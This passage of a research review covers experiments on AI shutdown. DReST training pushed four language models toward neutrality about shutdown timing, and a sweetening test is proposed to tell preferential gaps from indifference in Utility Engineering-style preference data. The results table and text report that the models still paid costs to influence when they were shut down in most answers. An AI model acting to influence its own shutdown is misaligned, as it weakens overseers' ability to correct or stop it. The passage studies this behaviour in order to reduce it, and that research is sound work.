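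| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

Two models fell below 50% on the small-gain test, which DReST could not have caused just by making them more erratic, since that would only move their answers towards 50%. The models also still chose to influence shutdown in about 95% of cases or more when doing so improved their score for at least one length and had no downside.

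The training therefore moved the models towards Neutrality, but not very far. A neutral agent would never pay in these tests, but all four models paid in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The models were also answering questions about imagined shutdowns, and the team plans to test agents that carry out real computer tasks.

### Measuring completeness in language models

These experiments try to create gaps, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at the preferences language models already have. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, repeating questions and swapping the order of the options.

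The researchers used how consistently a model favoured one outcome in each pair as a proxy for completeness. More capable models were more decisive and more consistent across comparisons. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and the value these models gave to a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

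This fits the prediction that more capable systems behave more like expected utility maximisers, at least for the models available in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might have preferential gaps, but their prompt allows only the answers "A" and "B". A model with a gap between two outcomes must therefore pick one, as an indifferent model must, and both may split their answers evenly. Greater decisiveness suggests fewer gaps and fewer cases of indifference combined, but it doesn't show which of the two remain. A model might even have a gap between two outcomes and always choose the same one out of habit.

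Nor does it settle the matter that a utility function fits the answers well. The researchers' statistical model gives each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose A and B both have an average of 0 and A+ has an average of 1. If the spread is 0.3 for A and A+ but 5 for B, the formula predicts that the language model chooses A+ over A 99% of the time, but A+ over B only 58% of the time. That is almost what we would expect from a gap between A and B. The formula fails only when we sweeten B as well. If B+ has an average of 1 and the same spread as B, the formula predicts that it beats B just 56% of the time, whereas a model with a gap would choose B+ over B reliably.

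A souring test, or the equivalent test with sweetenings, could tell a gap from indifference. The researcher would look for two outcomes that a language model chooses about equally often, then improve each of them just enough for the model to reliably choose the improved version over the original. The revealing comparisons are between the improved version of one outcome and the original version of the other:

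| Choice | If the model is indifferent | If it has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | about even | about even |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ |
| B+ or B | B+ | B+ |
| A+ or B | A+ | no reliable choice |
| B+ or A | B+ | no reliable choice |

The researcher should put each question to a fresh copy of the model and check the results for each order of the options separately. If a model always picks the first option listed, its answers will look evenly split once the two orders are combined, even though it isn't choosing randomly.

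The shutdown experiments provide some of this evidence. Before DReST training, the four language models scored between 0.03 and 0.23 for neutrality, so they usually chose the same trajectory length when given the same prompt repeatedly. After training, they chose much more randomly, and almost all of this randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order. The scores the models could earn also differed from prompt to prompt. A model with a fixed utility function would be indifferent between an early and a late shutdown only for certain combinations of these scores, so frequent random choice across many prompts looks more like a preferential gap than indifference. A more direct test would be to keep the score for an early shutdown fixed, raise the score for a late one step by step, and see whether the model ever starts to choose the late shutdown reliably.
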